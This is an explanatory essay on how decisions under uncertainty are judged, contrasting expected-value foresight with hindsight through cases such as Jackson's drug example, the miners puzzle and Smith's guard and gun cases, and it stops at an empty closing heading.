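# Judging decisions by expected value when outcomes are not known in advance

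## What is the difference between judging a decision by foresight and by hindsight?

Philosophers distinguish two ways of judging a decision made under uncertainty, that is, before its results are known. The decision can be judged by foresight (*ex ante*), based on what the person knew or could have known when making it, or by hindsight (*ex post*), based on what actually followed. Foresight is usually measured by expected value, an average of how good the possible results are, in which more likely results count for more.

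An essay on the ethics website Reducing Suffering describes a case in which foresight and hindsight favor different choices. A doctor must choose between two procedures for a patient. Procedure A is certain to cause 10 minutes of pain. Procedure B has a 90% chance of causing no pain and a 10% chance of causing 20 minutes of pain. Neither has any lasting effect. On average, B causes 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 20 = 2 minutes of pain, compared with 10 for A. The doctor therefore chooses B, but the less likely outcome occurs and the patient is in pain for 20 minutes.

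The choice was a mistake by hindsight, because A would have led to half as much pain. It was still sound by foresight, because nothing the doctor could have known beforehand favoured A. The essay argues for judging by foresight, because people judge decisions in order to improve later ones, and a doctor who faced the same choice again should pick B again.

### Expected value

An outcome is one way things might turn out if the agent (whoever or whatever is choosing) takes a given option. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, an outcome can include the act itself and the agent's identity and motives, as well as what happens afterwards.

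Each outcome has a probability between 0 and 1. Philosophers call this number a credence when it describes how strongly the agent believes something. A doctor who is 90% confident that B will be painless has a credence of 0.9 in that claim. The medical evidence might support a different number, for instance if the doctor misread a trial, and the expected value then depends on which of the two is used.

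Each outcome also has a utility, a number for how good or choiceworthy it is. The higher the number, the more reason there is to bring that outcome about. The expected value of an option is the sum, over all its possible outcomes, of each outcome's utility times its probability:

EV(option) = Σ P(outcome, given the option) × U(outcome)

Decision theorists more often call this sum expected utility. If each minute of pain counts as −1, A has an expected value of −10 and B has −2, so B is the better choice because its expected value is higher.

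The utilities don't have to be proportional to the minutes of pain, though. Someone might reasonably think that the second ten minutes are much worse than the first ten. If no pain still scores 0 and 10 minutes still scores −10, B stays ahead until 20 minutes scores below −100, or more than ten times as bad as 10 minutes. The doctor's choice therefore doesn't depend much on how pain is scored.

The case for B is less safe from changes to the worst case. If B's bad result were 200 minutes of pain instead of 20, with the same 10% chance and each minute again counted as −1, B's expected value would fall to −20 and A would be the better choice. But B would still turn out better than A nine times out of ten, so by the hindsight standard, a doctor who sensibly chose A every time would be wrong that often. People who equate good judgment with a good record of results tend to miss that the option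 with the highest expected value may not be the one most likely to turn out best.

### Good decisions with bad results, and the other combinations

Since a sound decision can end badly and a poor one can end well, there are four combinations.

| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound decision** | The doctor chooses B and the patient feels nothing. | The doctor chooses B and the patient has 20 minutes of pain. |
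| **Unsound decision** | A gambler takes a bet at terrible odds and wins. | A pet owner hands out pills without reading the label, and the animal gets sicker. |

When a sound decision ends well, it is good by both foresight and hindsight. With the original numbers, this happens with nine in ten of the doctor's patients.

A sound decision can have a much worse result than the doctor's did. In *Subjective Rightness* (2010), Holly Smith imagines a security guard, Pete, who has to tell office workers how to leave a skyscraper after a plane has hit it. Pete believes they have a 20% chance of surviving if they take the elevators, which may fail on the way down, and a 50% chance if they take the stairs, where they may not get out before the building collapses. He sends everyone to the stairs. The descent takes too long and they all die, although the elevators kept working long enough to have saved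 them.

PhilPapers' *Objective and Subjective Consequentialism* gives an example of a lucky gambler. Someone shakes a die in a cup and turns the cup over on the table. A player can pay six dollars to have the cup lifted, and wins twelve dollars if the die shows a six. The player cannot see the die, so the bet is a one-in-six chance of twelve dollars. That chance is worth two dollars, and paying six for it means an expected loss of four. The die happens to show a six, so a player who pays will double the money, but the bet is still a bad one given what the player knows when making it.

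In a more malicious version of Smith's case, another guard, Joan, also expects the elevators to fail. She bears a grudge against her ex-husband, so she directs everyone at his firm to the elevators. They all reach safety, whereas the stairs would have killed them.

Reducing Suffering also gives the example of Alice, a pet owner who neglects to read the dosage label and gives her sick bunny far too many pills. She expects to help, but her decision is still unsound by foresight because the standard covers what a person could have known as well as what they did know, and the dose was printed on the label.

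Judging a decision strictly by hindsight requires knowing what the other option would have led to, and often nobody ever finds out. Twenty minutes of pain is a bad result here only because the alternative was ten. Had the doctor chosen A, the patient would have had ten minutes of pain, and no one could have said whether B would have been painless on that occasion. In practice, people often make a different and much easier comparison, between the result and what they hoped for.

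### The act, the agent and the state of affairs

People who argue about whether the doctor "did the right thing" may be judging different things: the outcome, the doctor, or the choice of B. Both sides can agree that 20 minutes of pain is a worse outcome than 10. Whether the doctor deserves blame is a separate question. Foresight and hindsight give conflicting answers about whether choosing B was right.

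Moore (1912), in *Ethics*, distinguished whether an act is wrong from whether the person deserves blame. He held that to say people deserve blame is to say that it would be right to blame them, and blaming is a further act with its own consequences. Alice's mistake with the pills could therefore call for different responses. The Reducing Suffering essay recommends scolding her if that would make her more careful, and consoling her if scolding would only make her too depressed to look after the animal.

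Broad (1914), in *The Doctrine of Consequences in Ethics*, extended the point with the example of a cruel despot who likes flattery. A prisoner might do right to praise the despot's crimes if the praise would save the prisoner and a friend, but that would hardly make the crimes right.

Motives matter to only some of these verdicts. Moore thought that a motive never settles whether an act is right, since people sometimes act wrongly from the best of motives. Motive can still affect how much blame is appropriate, because one purpose of blame is to prevent repetition, and someone whose motive is unlikely to lead to wrongdoing again needs less deterring. And if good motives are valuable in themselves, the world is slightly better when someone does an act from a good motive than when they do the same act from a bad one. Joan is the clearest case for keeping the verdicts separate, because she deserves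 severe blame even though her advice had a splendid result.

### What makes an act right, and how to pick one

Calculating expected values takes time and requires numbers that people often lack. Whether this counts against expected value depends on whether one wants a criterion of rightness, which is an account of what makes an act right, or a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing an act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this distinction to R. Eugene Bales. In *Act-utilitarianism*, Bales (1971) defended the theory of that name, which holds roughly that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Critics had complained that applying the theory to concrete situations led to practical difficulties and paradoxes. Bales answered that such complaints fail because they confuse an account of what makes acts right with a method for making decisions.

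The doctor can use expected value in both roles, since the sum takes a few seconds. Suppose a second doctor has never calculated an expected value and chooses B because the hospital's guidelines recommend it. If B had the highest expected value on the evidence available, this doctor also chose rightly by that criterion. Broad held that whether anyone actually makes the calculation is irrelevant to whether the act is right. A third doctor might do the sum conscientiously but misplace a decimal point and wrongly choose A.

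Sometimes it is better, by the criterion itself, not to calculate. Russell (1910), in *Philosophical Essays*, considered a man who debates every day which of two ways of taking exercise would do him more good. Russell thought the man was wrong to deliberate at all, because deliberation is an act like any other and there is almost certainly some better use for the time.

For similar reasons, Russell was content for people to follow moral rules most of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Moral Philosophy* describes these as rules of thumb, which Russell thought people should break when doing so had better expected consequences. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, likewise argues that people who judge morality by consequences should recommend a decision procedure made up mostly of rules.

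An objection to expected value can concern its use as a procedure for making decisions or as a criterion for judging them. If someone objects that nobody could do the calculation in an emergency, they are criticising the procedure. Better arithmetic would not answer the objection that the calculation favoured something monstrous, because that is an objection to the criterion.

The hindsight standard can be used only as a criterion for judging decisions, not as a method for making them, because the results do not yet exist at the moment of choosing. A person who thinks the right act is whichever one turns out best must still guess which one that will be, and may use expected value to do so. Someone who judges by foresight and someone who judges by hindsight can therefore choose in the same way all their lives and still disagree about what made their choices right.

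### Where the question came from

The terms "subjectively right" and "objectively right" go back at least to the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who published *The Methods of Ethics* in 1874. According to Smith, Sidgwick called an act subjectively right when the agent believed it to be right, and objectively right when it was the agent's duty in the actual circumstances. He later modified his view of objective rightness, as he noted in an 1877 preface to a new edition.

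The dispute over actual and expected results took shape a generation later, between G. E. Moore and Bertrand Russell. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore held that people ought to do whatever will produce the best results on the whole. Russell enthusiastically accepted most of the book but rejected this claim. In "The Elements of Ethics", part of *Philosophical Essays*, he distinguished the "most fortunate" act, which will in fact have the best consequences, from the "wisest" act, which offers the greatest expectation of good given all the available data.

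Russell gave the example of men who did so much harm that the world would have been luckier if their nurses had killed them in infancy. No nurse had evidence that the child would do such harm, so killing him would not have been the wisest act. For Russell, the objectively right act was the wisest one. Moore replied in *Ethics* that whether an act is right depends on its actual results, while whether someone deserves praise or blame for it depends on foresight.

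Russell described the wisest act as the one that will "probably be most fortunate", and then as the one with the greatest expectation of good. He treated these descriptions as equivalent, but they can apply to different acts. When procedure B carries a 10% risk of 200 minutes of pain, B is probably the most fortunate choice, but A has the better expectation.

In 1914, Broad compared the two philosophers and noticed a closely related gap. Russell had not explained how to choose between an act with a good result and an act with a better but less likely one. Broad realized that multiplying the goodness of a result by its probability would close the gap, but he saw no reason to believe that the product measured anything in the world.

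## Is the right act simply the one that turns out best?

Moore thought an act is right if no alternative would have had better consequences, foreseen or not. Philosophers call this view fact-relative, or objective, because it makes rightness depend on all the facts, including ones the agent cannot know. Its defenders are called objectivists.

Moore saw how harsh this sounds when an unforeseeable accident spoils a careful choice. He answered by distinguishing wrongness from blame, so that a person who acted wrongly may even deserve praise. The view is harder to accept before the act, when all the evidence favours one option and it seems that the person ought to take it. Moore replied that a bystander would have good grounds for saying so, because it was probable, but that it might still be false. The person would deserve the strongest blame for choosing anything else, even if that choice was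 in fact the right one. Moore admitted that this was a paradox and accepted it.

Graham defends the same position in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness* with a more dramatic case. Gomez is looking for a lost wallet, and Chen could help by turning on the light. Chen doesn't know that the switch will set off a bomb that kills twenty people. Graham's objectivist says that flipping the switch is wrong but blameless, like taking a stranger's identical jacket from a cloakroom by mistake. Chen would even deserve blame for leaving the light off, since as far as Chen knows, that would just be unhelpful.

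This reply works well for people who are mistaken. Chen believes that flipping the switch is right, and ignorance is a familiar excuse. But as Smith points out, the reply doesn't work for people who are uncertain. Pete, the guard who sent the office workers to the stairs, never believed that he had found the way to save them, so he can't be excused on the ground that he thought his act was in fact the best one. An objectivist who speaks only of right acts and blameworthy people can't acknowledge that Pete chose the better of two bad bets.

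### Jackson's drug case

Pete at least chose the option that was more likely to be best. *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (Jackson, 1991) describes a doctor, Jill, who should not do that. She is treating John for a skin complaint that is a nuisance but not dangerous. Drug A will relieve it but not completely cure it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure John completely and the other will kill him, and Jill cannot tell which is which.

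The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy assigns a utility of 100 to a complete cure, 90 to partial relief and −100 to death, with B and C equally likely to be the cure.

| | If B is the cure | If C is the cure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Drug A** | 90 | 90 | 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 90 = 90 |
| **Drug B** | 100 | −100 | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0 |
| **Drug C** | −100 | 100 | 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 100 = 0 |

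Jill should prescribe drug A, even though it is the only drug she knows is not the best, because in either column some other drug scores 100. By Moore's standard, prescribing it is certain to be wrong. Yet if she gambled on B and it happened to cure John, most people would be appalled at the risk she took.

The verdict doesn't depend on the exact numbers. With these utilities, B has a higher expected value than A only if Jill is more than 95% confident that B is the cure. A utility of −100 is mild for death, since it makes killing John only as bad as curing him is good. If the utility of death were −10,000, she would need to be more than 99.9% confident.

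The case also refutes a natural fallback for anyone drawn to Moore's view, which is that Jill should do whatever is most likely to be best, since she cannot know which act is best. B and C each have a 50% chance of being best, and A has none, so under this rule she should choose B or C. She would then be taking a 50% risk of killing John to clear up the last of a skin complaint. The case also refutes the much weaker rule that one should never do what one knows is not best, because Jill should choose A even though she knows it is not best.

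### The miners

A similar case has become the standard one. Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010), in *Ifs and Oughts*, take it from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who credited Donald Regan. Ten miners are all in one shaft, either A or B, and floodwater is coming. The rescuers don't know which shaft they are in and have only enough sandbags to block one. If they block the right shaft, everyone lives. If they block the wrong one, all the water goes into the miners' shaft and everyone drowns. If they block neither, the water splits between the shafts and only the lowest miner drowns.

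| | Miners in A | Miners in B | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Block shaft A** | 10 saved | 0 saved | 5 |
| **Block shaft B** | 0 saved | 10 saved | 5 |
| **Block neither** | 9 saved | 9 saved | 9 |

The last column assumes that the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft. The rescuers should block neither shaft unless they are more than 90% sure where the miners are. Kolodny and MacFarlane think this is obvious and would follow from most moral theories, including ones that don't judge acts by their consequences.

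The fact-relative view has a clear drawback in this case, because rescuers who choose sensibly will always act wrongly by its standard, and they know this in advance. Once the water goes down, everyone will know which shaft the miners were in, and that blocking it would have saved the tenth miner.

Moore said that people may say "you ought to do this" when it is probably true. That doesn't help in the miners case, where "you ought to block neither" is certainly false by his standard. Kolodny and MacFarlane add that Moore's point was doubtful anyway. On a country road, a driver coming to a blind intersection can be nearly sure that no car is coming, so speeding through would probably turn out best. The driver still ought to slow down. If the only hazard were a mud puddle, speeding through might be fine, although the odds and the ranking of the outcomes would be the same. They credit Allan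 Gibbard with the diagnosis that the fact-relative standard only ranks outcomes, while a choice under uncertainty depends on how far apart they are in value.

### The objectivists' replies

Fred Feldman, an objectivist, discussed a case with the same structure as Jill's and still held that the right act is the one that is in fact best. An objectivist can call prescribing drug A prudent or blameless while denying that it is right, and so doesn't have to recommend gambling with drug B.

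On Graham's account, conscientious people care about how serious a wrong is as well as whether an act is wrong, so they will accept a small wrong to avoid the risk of a grave one. As the philosopher Thomas Hurka explains it, Jill can aim to minimise the expected seriousness of her wrongdoing instead of her chance of doing wrong.

Suppose an act is wrong to the extent that its outcome falls short of the best one available. Drug A always falls short by 10. Drug B falls short by 0 if it is the cure and by 200 if it is the poison, for an average of 100. In general, an option's expected shortfall is the average score of the best available outcome minus the option's expected value. In Jill's case, the best available outcome has an average score of 100 whichever drug she picks, so the drug with the smallest expected shortfall also has the highest expected value. If wrongness is measured this way,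 the objectivist and the defender of expected value will never disagree about what to do.

Critics also say that objectivism is useless as a guide because nobody knows all the facts. Graham replies by comparing it to hedonism, here the theory that a person's well-being consists of pleasure and the absence of pain. The truth of hedonism doesn't depend on what anyone believes about the future, yet selfish people can still use it under uncertainty by scoring each possible outcome for pleasure and pain and then applying a sensible rule for choosing among risks. A conscientious person could do the same with an objective moral theory. If someone objects that the rule for risks then supplies part of the guidance, Graham answers that every moral theory needs outside help, if only from logic.

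That seems a fair answer, but it concedes a lot. The objectivist now makes every choice by expected value, or something close to it, and all that remains of objectivism is the use of the word "right" for whatever turns out best. Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, asks what purpose that word still serves. If degrees of wrongness are quantities that Jill can multiply by probabilities, they serve the same purpose as degrees of badness, and it is enough to say that A is not the best drug. If they are only a ranking, Jill cannot use the theory to tell how much risk of a worse wrong is worth taking.

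### Advice from someone who knows more

The objectivist's case is stronger when someone better informed gives advice. Suppose the rescuers have decided to leave both shafts open, and someone who knows that the miners are in shaft A tells them, "No, you ought to block shaft A." The adviser seems to be contradicting the rescuers and to be right. But the rescuers had already reached the correct answer on the evidence they had. Judith Jarvis Thomson concluded that an adviser's job is "to find out what is the case", and not merely to study what the person asking believes.

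Mason discusses a smaller example from Graham. Someone has promised to turn on a light at 6 p.m. and has no reason to think that it is 6 p.m. yet. A friend who knows the time says, "You are obliged to turn on the light." If the friend is right, the obligation does not depend on the evidence that the person who made the promise has.

One answer is that the advice changes the rescuers' evidence, so once they hear where the miners are, blocking shaft A becomes the best choice given what they know. Kolodny and MacFarlane find this inadequate because the adviser, in saying "no", was disagreeing with what the rescuers had just concluded. The answer also fails if the rescuers have reason to distrust the adviser, since they then learn nothing from the remark. Michael Zimmerman, who defends an evidence-relative view, has suggested that the adviser is telling a lie that morality requires.

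Mason thinks this is clumsy and offers a simpler account, in which "You ought to do this" can be short for "the evidence from where I stand points to this". If a colleague told Jill that she should prescribe B, Jill would ask what the colleague knew. She would not reply that the claim was false given her own evidence, or just obey.

A further case from Kolodny and MacFarlane is a stronger objection to objectivism. This time the adviser has no idea where the miners are but understands the water better than the rescuers do. If the rescuers leave both shafts open, a clay wall will collapse and seal off shaft A, so all the water will go into B. If they block B, all of it will go into A. If they block A, the sandbags will eventually give way, the water will split, and only one miner will die. The adviser will naturally say, "You ought to block shaft A." Yet blocking A is certain not to turn out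 best, because leaving both shafts open would save all ten miners if they are in A, and blocking B would save all ten if they are in B.

So advisers name the act that looks best given what they know, which is not always the act that is best given all the facts. They usually know more than the person they are advising. The blog post *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021) makes the same objection to Graham's argument. Advice shows that people want to act on better information than they have, but it gives little support to a standard that only someone with complete information could apply.

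### Mason's case for the evidence-relative view

Mason defends the view that the right act is the one a reasonable person would choose given the uncertainty the agent cannot avoid. Many who hold such views argue that morality has to be usable. Mason doesn't rely on this argument, because Smith's version of Jackson's example works against the evidence-relative view. Suppose Jill can give a patient a safe treatment, after which he will probably lose a foot, or one of two others, one of which cures and one of which kills. Jill knows that a more capable doctor could work out from her evidence which is which, but that she can't. She therefore knows that the safe treatment is not the one her evidence best supports, but she should still choose it. An argument from usability would therefore count against Mason's view as well as Moore's.

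Mason gives the example of a tennis player who must choose among three strategies. One is sure to win plenty of points but lose the match. One of the other two will bring an easy victory and the other a crushing defeat, but the player can't tell which is which. The player should gamble on one of those two, because only winning the match counts. Mason calls the moral equivalent of this attitude "bestness fetishism", the view that only the best possible outcome has any worth.

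In medicine, by contrast, a partial recovery is much better than death. Mason compares a company that wants its software to make as much money as possible from investments. The designers would be foolish to write a program that always chose the investment with the best chance of the top return, however ruinous its other possible results. They would have it balance gains against risks. If goodness comes in amounts, and the point of acting rightly is to produce more of it, then the instruction to act rightly already includes an instruction to allow for risk.

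Julia Driver has argued that the objective "ought" must still come first, because otherwise nothing would explain why Jill would do better with more information. Mason answers that Jill would do better because a cured patient is a better outcome than a partly cured one. This explanation needs a notion of the best outcome, which nobody in this debate rejects.

Mason's argument doesn't apply to every moral theory. In a case with three buttons, the first will kill one person. One of the other two will kill a thousand people and the other will kill nobody, but the person choosing can't tell which is which. A strict absolutist, who thinks the rule against killing has no exceptions and no degrees, can't recommend any button as second-best. Mason accepts this, and compares the absolutist's rule to a sponge cake recipe in which brown sugar can replace white but nothing can replace the eggs. Most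 moral theories give some weight to how good the results are, though, and Mason's argument applies to them to that extent.

It also does not establish that decisions should be judged by expected value. Jill and the rescuers would make the same choices if their rule were to pick the option with the least bad worst outcome. Mason leaves room for such a rule, for instance where the risk would fall mostly on one person or group. The cases do show that a standard for choosing under uncertainty has to account for how bad the bad outcomes are.

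### One "ought" or several

Since both sides tell Jill to prescribe drug A, some philosophers suspect that they disagree only about what "ought" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Andrew Sepielli's terms, "dividers" for those who think that "ought" has several legitimate senses and "debaters" for those who think that it has one, so that at most one side can be right.

Ordinary speech favours the view that "right" has more than one sense, because people can correctly use the word in different ways about the same decision. Mason imagines Jill discovering afterwards that blood type determines which drug is the cure. She might say that the right thing would have been to prescribe B, because she wants to learn from the case. John might say that she did the right thing by prescribing the safe drug, because he wants doctors to behave rationally.

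Graham argues that a conscientious person who wonders "What would it be wrong for me to do?" is asking one question, to which rival theories of wrongness give competing answers. *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* replies that such a person has both an ultimate concern and a choice to make. The concern is with how good or bad things will actually be, which is a matter of degree and doesn't depend on anyone's evidence. On this view, the person should choose the option with the best prospects on the evidence.

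The post also argues that a conscientious person's ultimate concern can't be avoiding wrongdoing. Suppose you will soon be able to help someone a lot, help a little or do nothing, and you expect to help only a little, which would be wrong. Then you learn that, through no fault of yours, you may lose the power to help at all. If you did, doing nothing would be permissible. This plainly isn't good news, but it would be if your goal were to avoid acting wrongly.

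Kolodny and MacFarlane object to splitting the word into two senses because the rescuers and their adviser would then be talking past each other, the rescuers about the evidence and the adviser about the facts. Two senses would also be too few. The adviser who understands the water but doesn't know where the miners are is speaking neither about all the facts nor about the rescuers' evidence, and other cases would need further senses.

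Kolodny and MacFarlane also use the miners to construct a paradox. If the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A. If the miners are in B, the rescuers ought to block B. The miners are in one or the other, so it seems to follow that the rescuers ought to block A or ought to block B. Yet they ought to block neither. Kolodny and MacFarlane resolve the paradox by denying that modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer "Q" from "if P, then Q" and "P", is always valid.

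A less drastic treatment makes every "ought" relative to some body of information. Wolfgang Schwarz shows how this yields each verdict. The rescuers ought to block the shaft that holds the miners relative to the facts, but neither shaft relative to what they know. The "if" sentences add a supposition to what they know, so blocking A looks right when we suppose that the miners are there. Kolodny and MacFarlane also object to simple versions of this idea, in which "ought" always refers to the speaker's own evidence. On those versions, the rescuers and the adviser would disagree no more than a person in Miami who says "it is warm here" disagrees with a person in Anchorage who says that it isn't. This is a real difficulty for a theory of what "ought" means, but it gives the rescuers no reason to block a shaft.

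Even dividers tend to assume that the fact-relative "ought" is the better guide whenever we know what we ought to do in that sense. Muñoz and Spencer, in *Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'*, argue that this is also false. Whichever shaft the miners are in, the rescuer objectively ought to block it. If she ought to block shaft A, then she ought to block a shaft, just as someone who ought to go to Paris ought to go to France. So the rescuer knows that she objectively ought to block a shaft, even though she should not block one.

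The post *Monotonicity and Inadvisable Oughts* (2020) rejects the step from "block shaft A" to "block a shaft". Blocking a shaft might kill everyone, depending on how the rescuer did it, and nobody objectively ought to do something that would kill everyone. On either account, the rescuer can't get good advice from the fact-relative standard, because its sound instruction is to block a particular shaft and the rescuer doesn't know which one.

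### Is there a fact about what the other option would have led to?

Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, doubts the assumption behind all of this, that the best act exists and is merely hard to identify. Suppose you could help an old lady across the street or go to the pub, and you help her. By the usual formula, this was right if its consequences were better than those of going to the pub. But you didn't go to the pub, so going there had no consequences. Taken literally, the formula makes whatever anyone does trivially both the best act and the worst.

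Objectivists presumably mean the consequences that the other act would have had. Hájek thinks that often there is no truth about those either. Suppose someone would have tossed a fair coin after you got to the pub. It is true neither that the coin would have landed heads nor that it would have landed tails, because it might have done either. The same goes for every later event that depends on chance, including which children people would have conceived and what those children would have done. This goes beyond cluelessness, the problem that nobody can estimate an act's overall long-term consequences, because if Hájek is right, there is often no truth about them to estimate.

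Even if the world is deterministic, so that its state at one time fixes everything that happens later, "if you had gone to the pub" doesn't specify such a state. You might have arrived 17 or 18 milliseconds past a given second, and a difference that small could eventually change who is born. A more exact description creates a different problem, which Hájek calls clumsiness. Nobody can choose to arrive at one millisecond instead of the next, so an act described that finely is no longer one of the agent's options.

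Some philosophers reply that there are brute facts about what would have happened, but that we can't discover them. They compare these facts to predictions such as "This coin will land heads," which may be true now although nobody can know it yet. Hájek answers that a prediction about a coin is settled when the coin lands, whereas nothing ever settles how an untossed coin would have landed. The appeal to brute facts also requires an enormous number of them, at least one for every way things might have gone differently.

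The objection is stronger in some cases than in others. When Jill and the rescuers choose, the relevant facts are already fixed, since one of the drugs is poison and the miners are in a particular shaft. If we consider only the near future, it makes good sense to say that B would have cured John. Hájek grants that this is common sense, although he holds that most such statements are false. The objection is stronger for the doctor whose procedure had a 90% chance of being painless. If that figure reflects real chance, and the doctor chooses the other, safer procedure, there may be no fact about whether the risky one would have hurt. We then can't use the hindsight standard to judge whether the doctor chose rightly, because there is nothing to compare the result with.

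Looking only at the near future doesn't always help either. Hájek imagines a psychopath who could set up a device that will destroy the world if a fair coin lands heads. It isn't true that billions of people would die if he did this, since the coin might land tails. If we judge the act only by what would happen, we therefore miss most of what is wrong with it. We could count the risk to people as a harm in itself, but that harm is much less bad than their possible deaths.

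Hájek proposes defining rightness in terms of probabilities. An option nobody takes has no consequences, but there can still be a chance of a particular consequence given that someone takes it. One version uses objective chances, which are features of the world whether or not anyone knows them. On this version, the psychopath acts wrongly however the coin lands. But it does not solve Jill's problem. If John's body already determines which drug will cure him, the objective chance that the curative drug will work is close to 1, so by this standard she should prescribe a drug she cannot identify. Hájek's other version uses credences instead, as Jackson did. On that version she should prescribe drug A, and nothing she later learns about B or C can make her choice wrong.

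## Whose information should a decision be judged by?

An option has an expected value only relative to some body of information, and different bodies of information can give it very different expected values. Jill is right to prescribe drug A if we judge her decision by her own credences. But her credences might not match her evidence, and she might have less evidence than she should.

The online essay *Reference Frames for Expected Value* illustrates this with George, who mortgages his house to buy lottery tickets and becomes a millionaire. If George was convinced that he would probably win, the tickets had a high expected value relative to his beliefs, but a low one relative to what anyone who understands lotteries knows. For someone with a perfect simulation of the universe, who could see the winning numbers in advance, they were an excellent buy. The essay treats actual value as expected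 value given complete information. If so, the hindsight standard is at one end of a scale, and the question is how much information to assume when judging a decision.

A belief-relative standard judges a decision by what the agent believed, while an evidence-relative standard judges it by what the agent's evidence supported, whether or not the agent believed it. A judge might also count what the agent could have found out with reasonable effort or expense, or even everything the judge knows.

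What a person believes and what their evidence supports usually agree, but they differ for a sincere fanatic. Mason imagines an officer, brainwashed by years in the army, who orders a court martial because he really thinks it is his duty. The two also differ when someone misreads good evidence. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Zimmerman alters Jackson's case so that drug A would in fact be best for John, Jill believes B would be, and the evidence available to her points to C.

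Some people decide without checking evidence that was available to them. Smith, in *The moral clout of reasonable beliefs*, describes a gunman who bursts into a doctoral examination and throws down two handguns, one loaded and one empty. He gives Linda, the student's supervisor, one minute to inspect them. She must then fire one at the student, or he will shoot everyone. Linda is too flustered to inspect the guns. All she knows is that guns of type A misfire slightly more often, so she picks gun A, which turns out to be loaded, and the student dies.

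| | By the agent's beliefs | By the agent's evidence | By what the agent could have found out | By what the judge knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The officer orders the court martial** | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| **Jill prescribes drug B** | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| **Linda fires gun A** | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| **George buys the tickets** | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

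The table assumes that the officer had good reason to think the court martial was unjust and that George had seen the odds and ignored them.

The judge's information is the easiest of these to reject. If we judged by it, George's purchase would be a bad decision the day before the draw and a good one the day after, although nothing about how he decided would have changed. The second verdict also wouldn't improve anyone's later decisions because, as a reader points out in a comment on the essay, people can imitate "buy a ticket" but not "buy a winning ticket".

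### Zimmerman's argument for evidence

Like Graham, Zimmerman thinks that a conscientious person who asks "What ought I to do?" is asking about only one of these standards. Suppose Jill asks which drug to give John, and you reply that she ought objectively to give A, subjectively B and prospectively (Zimmerman's word for evidence-relatively) C. She could fairly complain that you hadn't answered her question, since she still doesn't know which drug to give.

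Zimmerman returns to the original case to show which standard the doctor is asking about, and adds the premise that conscientious people never deliberately do what they believe to be wrong. A conscientious doctor who can't tell the cure from the poison prescribes the safe drug, even though she knows it isn't the best one. So prescribing it can't be wrong, and the fact-relative view must be false.

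In its place, Zimmerman proposes that people ought to choose the option with the greatest "expectable" value. This is expected value calculated with the credences that the agent's evidence warrants, including credences about how good or bad the outcomes are. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Ignorance and Moral Obligation*, a review of Zimmerman's later book of that name, shows why credences about value must be included. Suppose Jill could cure John with either of two drugs, or partly cure him with a third. Making one of the first two means killing a dog, and making the other means wiping out the last of an unremarkable species of lichen. Someone she trusts tells her that one of these acts would destroy something of immense importance, but not which. Jill knows all the ordinary facts, but she should still choose the partial cure because she doesn't know which act would do this.

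So far the argument counts only against the fact-relative view. After reading H. A. Prichard, W. D. Ross also rejected that view, but in favour of the belief-relative one. One of Ross's arguments was that people are to blame exactly when they fail in an obligation, and exactly when they fail to do what they think best, so their obligation must be to do what they think best. Zimmerman answers that this leaves no room for excuses, because nobody could then do wrong without being to blame.

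Mason lists Zimmerman's other objections. If people's duties depended only on their beliefs, they could always discover their duties by introspection, anyone with no opinion about what is best would have no duties, and even Hitler would have acted rightly if he was sincere. The second objection works against Ross's view that the right act is whatever the agent believes to be best. It doesn't work against expected value calculated from the agent's credences, because Jill can have credences about B and C without having an opinion about which is better.

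The fanatic is harder to deal with. On Mason's reading, Jackson's own theory uses the agent's actual beliefs about the facts but the true values of the outcomes, so fanatics with monstrous values don't act rightly just by being sincere. But this doesn't cover a fanatic who is convinced, on no evidence, that the neighbours are poisoning the well, because that is a belief about the facts.

### Smith's argument for belief

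The standard is meant for people who have to choose without knowing all the facts, so Smith requires that they be able to use it when they choose, with whatever information and intelligence they have. To use a rule in Smith's sense, a person only has to be able to get an instruction from it, even if they are wrong about the facts. For example, a driver who follows the rule "stop at red lights" and brakes because they mistake a red beer advertisement for a red light has used the rule, although the light was green.

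Evidence-relative standards often fail even this test, because people don't always know what their evidence supports. The mathematical truths they believe entail countless others they have never worked out. A standard based on what the agent could have found out does worse. By that standard, Linda should fire the gun she would have believed empty if she had inspected both, but she has no idea which gun that is.

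Smith concludes that Linda was wrong not to inspect the guns, and then right to fire gun A. One might object that the first failure makes the second choice wrong too, just as a conclusion drawn from an unjustified belief is itself unjustified. Smith replies that people have to make the best of a bad situation, even one they created. In Smith's example, Judy foolishly takes out a mortgage she can't afford. If that mistake made every choice that depended on it wrong, Judy would act wrongly whether she made a payment or missed one.

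Treating the inquiry and the act as two decisions also gives another explanation for some cases that seem to support the evidence-relative view. Brad, a physician's assistant, is sure he remembers how to give a migraine drug, so he injects it into the patient's muscle without checking the label. The drug should have been given by intravenous drip, and the patient loses an arm. Brad plainly acted wrongly, although he believed he was giving the drug correctly. Smith argues that this is because Brad had a better option even given his own beliefs, which was to read the label first.

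That explanation works only if Brad had some doubt. Suppose he was 99.9% sure, and that a correct dose scores 100 and the amputation −1,000. Injecting at once then has an expected value of 0.999 × 100 + 0.001 × (−1,000) = 98.9. Reading the label first raises this by 1.1, to 100, which is enough to justify a few seconds' work. If he was completely certain, reading it was worth nothing relative to his beliefs, and Smith would have to find an earlier fault. The belief-relative standard therefore judges people most leniently when their overconfidence makes them most dangerous.

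### Each view's hard cases

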